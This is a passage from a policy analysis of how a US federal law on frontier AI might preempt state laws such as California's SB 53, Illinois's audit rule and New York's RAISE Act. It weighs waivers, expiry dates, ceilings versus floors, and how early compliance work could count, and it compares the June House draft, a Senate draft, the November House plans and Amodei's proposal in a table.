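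Politics can also undo a waiver, as in 2025, when Congress and President Trump revoked the waivers for several of California's vehicle rules. A state that expects the next administration to cancel its waiver has less reason to spend a legislative session on the law. The chemicals law grants a waiver automatically if the agency misses its deadline, which protects a state against delay but not against later revocation.

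### When do the federal duties start and end?

A federal law that bars state laws can remove state duties before its own duties begin. In the June draft, the clause barring state laws would have taken effect immediately, but large developers would have had up to a year to arrange their first audit. Suppose Congress had enacted the draft on January 1, 2027, when an Illinois audit requirement was already in force. Illinois could no longer have enforced its requirement, and no federal audit would have been due until January 1, 2028. The gap could have been longer if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that was to license the auditors, had fallen behind.

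Congress could keep each state duty in force until developers have to comply with the matching federal one. Incident reporting might switch to the federal rule within weeks, and audits a year later. States would then have less reason to abandon a law just because Congress was about to act. The drawback is that companies would have to follow the state rules for a short time and then change to the federal ones. Somebody would also have to decide which duties match.

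The June draft handled the end of the bar on state laws better. According to DLA Piper, the bar would have expired after three years, at the same time as the main federal duties on transparency and auditing. States could therefore have acted once the federal duties ended.

The draft could still have left a gap at that point. It barred states from "establishing" laws as well as enforcing them, so a state might not have been able to pass a replacement until the bar ended. The Texas legislature normally meets only every other year, so Texas could have lost much more than three years. Congress could avoid this by letting states pass laws during the bar that take effect only when it expires.

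#### Automatic expiry

An expiry date protects states from an agency or a Congress that never finishes its work. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said the three-year limit would force Congress to "remain engaged". Companies would have less certainty, since a developer that built its compliance programme around the federal standard might face new state laws three years later.

Congress can also renew the bar. Alvarez cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act as an example of careful drafting, partly because it had an expiry date. But Congress extended the Act's original three-year bar several times and made it permanent in 2016. If Congress had an even chance of renewing a three-year AI bar for another three years each time it was due to expire, the bar would last six years on average.

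Even a three-year bar on state laws may be too long for AI. Bullock worries more about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer, than about those the June draft would have displaced. A shorter bar would block fewer of these later laws. A bar could also end early if the federal agency missed a deadline, so that states would not have to wait for it.

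#### Fixed dates

A fixed start date gives companies less reason to put off preparing, which is partly why the EU chose fixed dates for its duties on high-risk AI systems. But if the detailed rules are late, companies have to comply without them.

An audit requirement like Illinois's might start on time but produce paperwork and little safety. Bullock notes that the law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices, but gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. Since AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible.

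Congress could set a fixed date and specify which requirements apply if the agency has not finished its rules by then. For example, developers might have to publish the results of their existing tests from that date, and follow a common testing method once the agency had published one. This would provide some protection on time without making companies guess which method the agency will choose.

### Making early work count

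A company that is waiting for information will start sooner if officials publish the main requirements early. In the earlier example of a safeguard that costs 100, if there is an even chance that the rules will require a completely different design, the company should act a year early only if it gains at least 54.5 from doing so. If early publication cut that chance to 10 percent, the minimum gain would fall to 18.2.

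The June draft was specific enough about some duties that a developer could have started on them as soon as the bill passed. It listed what a safety framework had to cover, including how a developer sets its risk thresholds, protects its model weights and decides whether to use a model internally. But the draft left the licensing of auditors and the minimum requirements for audits to later regulations, so a developer that hired an auditor early might have chosen one that never received a licence.

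Officials who publish a requirement early may become reluctant to correct it once companies have spent money on it. They can limit this problem by first publishing the parts they are least likely to change, such as the duty to keep test records, and leaving reporting formats until later.

#### Accepting work done under another rule

The federal government could accept documents and audits that companies prepared under state law. For instance, a developer with a framework published under SB 53 might be able to use it for the first year of the federal duty. Companies would then have to repeat less of their work, so this helps even when officials cannot yet say what the final rule will require.

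However, if the earlier rule was weak, automatic acceptance would mean the government accepts weak work. Bullock says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in general terms. Such a document would then pass as a federal safety plan. A time limit on acceptance would reduce the harm, and Congress could require companies to fill any gaps before the limit expired.

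SB 53 already allows recognition in the other direction, though only for incident reporting and not for safety frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. Following them satisfies California's reporting duty, and breaking them violates SB 53.

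This would be most useful alongside a federal floor, since federal and state duties would both remain in force but a developer could satisfy them with one report. The federal definition of an incident would still have to be close enough to California's. California might reject the June draft's definition because it omitted deception by the model.

New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A federal rule that allowed 15 days would be weaker on that point, so New York would have little reason to treat it as equivalent. If Congress wants one report to satisfy every state, it will probably have to adopt the shortest deadline or persuade the states to accept a longer one.

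The Business Software Alliance suggests a broader version that would exempt companies from state transparency duties if they meet a federal standard. But the group also says the federal disclosure expectations could be voluntary, so a company might escape a compulsory state duty by following a weaker federal standard. California's equivalence test is meant to prevent this.

#### Baselines and promises

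Legislators can avoid penalising companies that act early by setting the same standard for every company, such as protection against a certain kind of attacker, or by measuring progress from a baseline year that ended before anyone expected the rule. A common standard is harder to write, though, and may be too easy for some companies and unaffordable for others.

The June draft contained a less obvious penalty for early effort. Like SB 53, it would have required large developers to follow their own frameworks. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Suppose one developer promised to test its models monthly but tested them every two months, while another promised one test a year and ran it. The first could be fined even though it tested six times as often.

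The draft would have partly addressed this by having auditors also judge whether each framework was adequate. But Bullock found it unclear what would happen to a developer whose safeguards an auditor judged inadequate. A developer with an unambitious framework might therefore have risked only a bad report, while one with an ambitious framework would have risked a fine.

Congress could instead set a common minimum and fine companies that fall below it. A company that had promised more could reduce its extra commitments after giving public notice. Companies would then take less risk in publishing ambitious promises, but they could also abandon them more easily.

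### The case for one national standard

Many companies want a ceiling, and their best argument is that a developer cannot easily train a separate frontier model for each state. If one state requires a change in training, or a certain test before release, the effect is national, and people in the other 49 states live with a decision made by legislators they did not elect. Obernolte and Trahan, whose joint article DLA Piper quotes, add that the risks also cross state lines, so protection should not depend on where someone lives.

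Differing rules could also become expensive. Suppose ten states each required two audits a year by an auditor they had licensed themselves, at $2 million per audit. A developer would pay $40 million a year, compared with $4 million under a single federal requirement. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the state audits would take 8 percent. Scarce safety specialists would also have to describe the same test in ten formats, using time they might otherwise spend looking for new dangers.

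A single federal rule could be better as well as cheaper. Bullock, who opposes the June draft's broad ceiling, argues that states lack the expertise and resources to run a complicated audit system for companies based elsewhere. The federal government has more experience writing technical rules and is the only realistic choice for work involving national security.

The last argument for a ceiling is that some legislators will vote for federal safety duties only if the same law limits the states, so insisting on a floor may mean getting no federal law. Suppose new federal duties would be worth 100 to the public, and Congress has a 50 percent chance of passing them with a ceiling but only a 20 percent chance without one. If the ceiling would also eliminate current and future state laws worth c, then on average a bill with a ceiling is worth 0.5 × (100 − c) and a bill without one is worth 20.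 Supporters of safety rules should accept the ceiling if c is below 60.

#### Replies to the industry

The state laws that matter most to frontier developers do not yet differ much. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical. Where deadlines differ, a company can meet the shortest one everywhere. The ten separate audits in the example could happen, but of these three states, only Illinois requires outside audits so far.

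Alvarez argues that large technology companies can afford to comply with differing state laws. The figures above support this, since $40 million is less than 0.1 percent of $50 billion in revenue. Smaller companies have a better case against differing laws, as Alvarez partly concedes. But the heaviest duties in the state frontier laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so Congress does not need a ceiling to protect most startups from them.

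Alvarez also notes that technology companies have opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a common standard. Some companies asking for a national AI standard may therefore not support a strict one, but the costs of differing rules may still be real.

Another reply is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work best, and states can try different ones. If their laws actually conflict, Congress can step in then, as Alvarez says it did in the 1990s after courts disagreed about the liability of online platforms. This is a good argument for letting product rules vary, since a state can observe the results among its own residents. It is weaker for catastrophic risks, because a state cannot learn much about its rule from the absence of a rare disaster, and any disaster would affect other states too.

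Not all companies want a broad ceiling. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026) quotes Anthropic as arguing that preemption should be "construed narrowly" and that doubtful cases should be decided in the states' favour.

The argument for uniformity is strongest for forms, definitions and auditors' licences, where differences cost money and add little safety, and much weaker for the level of protection. Congress could therefore make states accept one federal reporting form and any federally licensed auditor, but let them require more frequent audits or cover additional risks. This would avoid most of the duplicated work and still give states a reason to legislate. It would not satisfy a company whose real objection is to a strict state rule on training.

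Letting states enforce a federal rule is a weaker compromise. Under the June draft, state attorneys general could have received audit reports and sued developers, which would have kept some expertise in the states until the ceiling expired. But a suit by the federal attorney general over the same violations would have paused the state's case. States also could not have added a duty that Congress had overlooked.

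### How the current proposals compare

Only the June draft, of the four proposals in the table, has a full legislative text, so the table shows what each proposal would do and what drafters have yet to publish or write. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, also has a full text. The table covers the November plans instead because Trahan said that month that the Act's ceiling would become a floor.

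| Proposal | State laws | Start and end | Early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| June House draft | Ceiling on laws about developing models; no exemption for existing ones and no waiver in the preemption section | Bar has no delayed start; first audit due within a year; bar and main duties expire after three years | Main contents of frameworks set out in the bill; fines for breaking a developer's own framework |
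| Senate draft, mid-September | Would override state AI laws; exact scope unpublished | Unpublished | General duty of care; details unpublished |
| November House plans | Floor | No full text by the end of November | No full text by the end of November |
| Amodei's proposal | Outline only; Anthropic has separately asked for narrow preemption | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between much stronger models; start date for drafters to set | Risk assessments and outside testing, which developers can begin now |

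The most useful change to the June draft would have been to keep state duties in force until the federal duties applied. That would have closed the gap in audits and kept the single standard its sponsors wanted.

The Senate negotiators' general duty of care does not depend on one format or test, so early safety work could count toward it. But a company might not know how much care was enough until a court or regulator told it. According to Stan, a developer could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model's release. The bill could make the standard clearer by listing some practices that count as evidence of care, as long as companies did not treat the list as all they had to do.

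The November House plans would need fewer special clauses if they set a floor, because states could keep their existing stricter laws and pass new ones without needing waivers or an expiry date. The sponsors would still have to define "more protective", set start dates and decide whether a state report could satisfy the federal duty. A floor alone also wouldn't help a company that is waiting for technical details.

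In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers could start on the first three before any law passed, and would be more likely to do so if that work would later count toward compliance.

A law requiring the proposed wait before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one would need to define what the model is compared with. If the comparison were only with the developer's own previous model, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. If the law took effect 60 days into a voluntary pause and didn't count those days, the developer might have to start the wait again. A company that foresaw this would have a reason not to pause until the law required it. Drafters could remove that reason by counting the days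 already waited.
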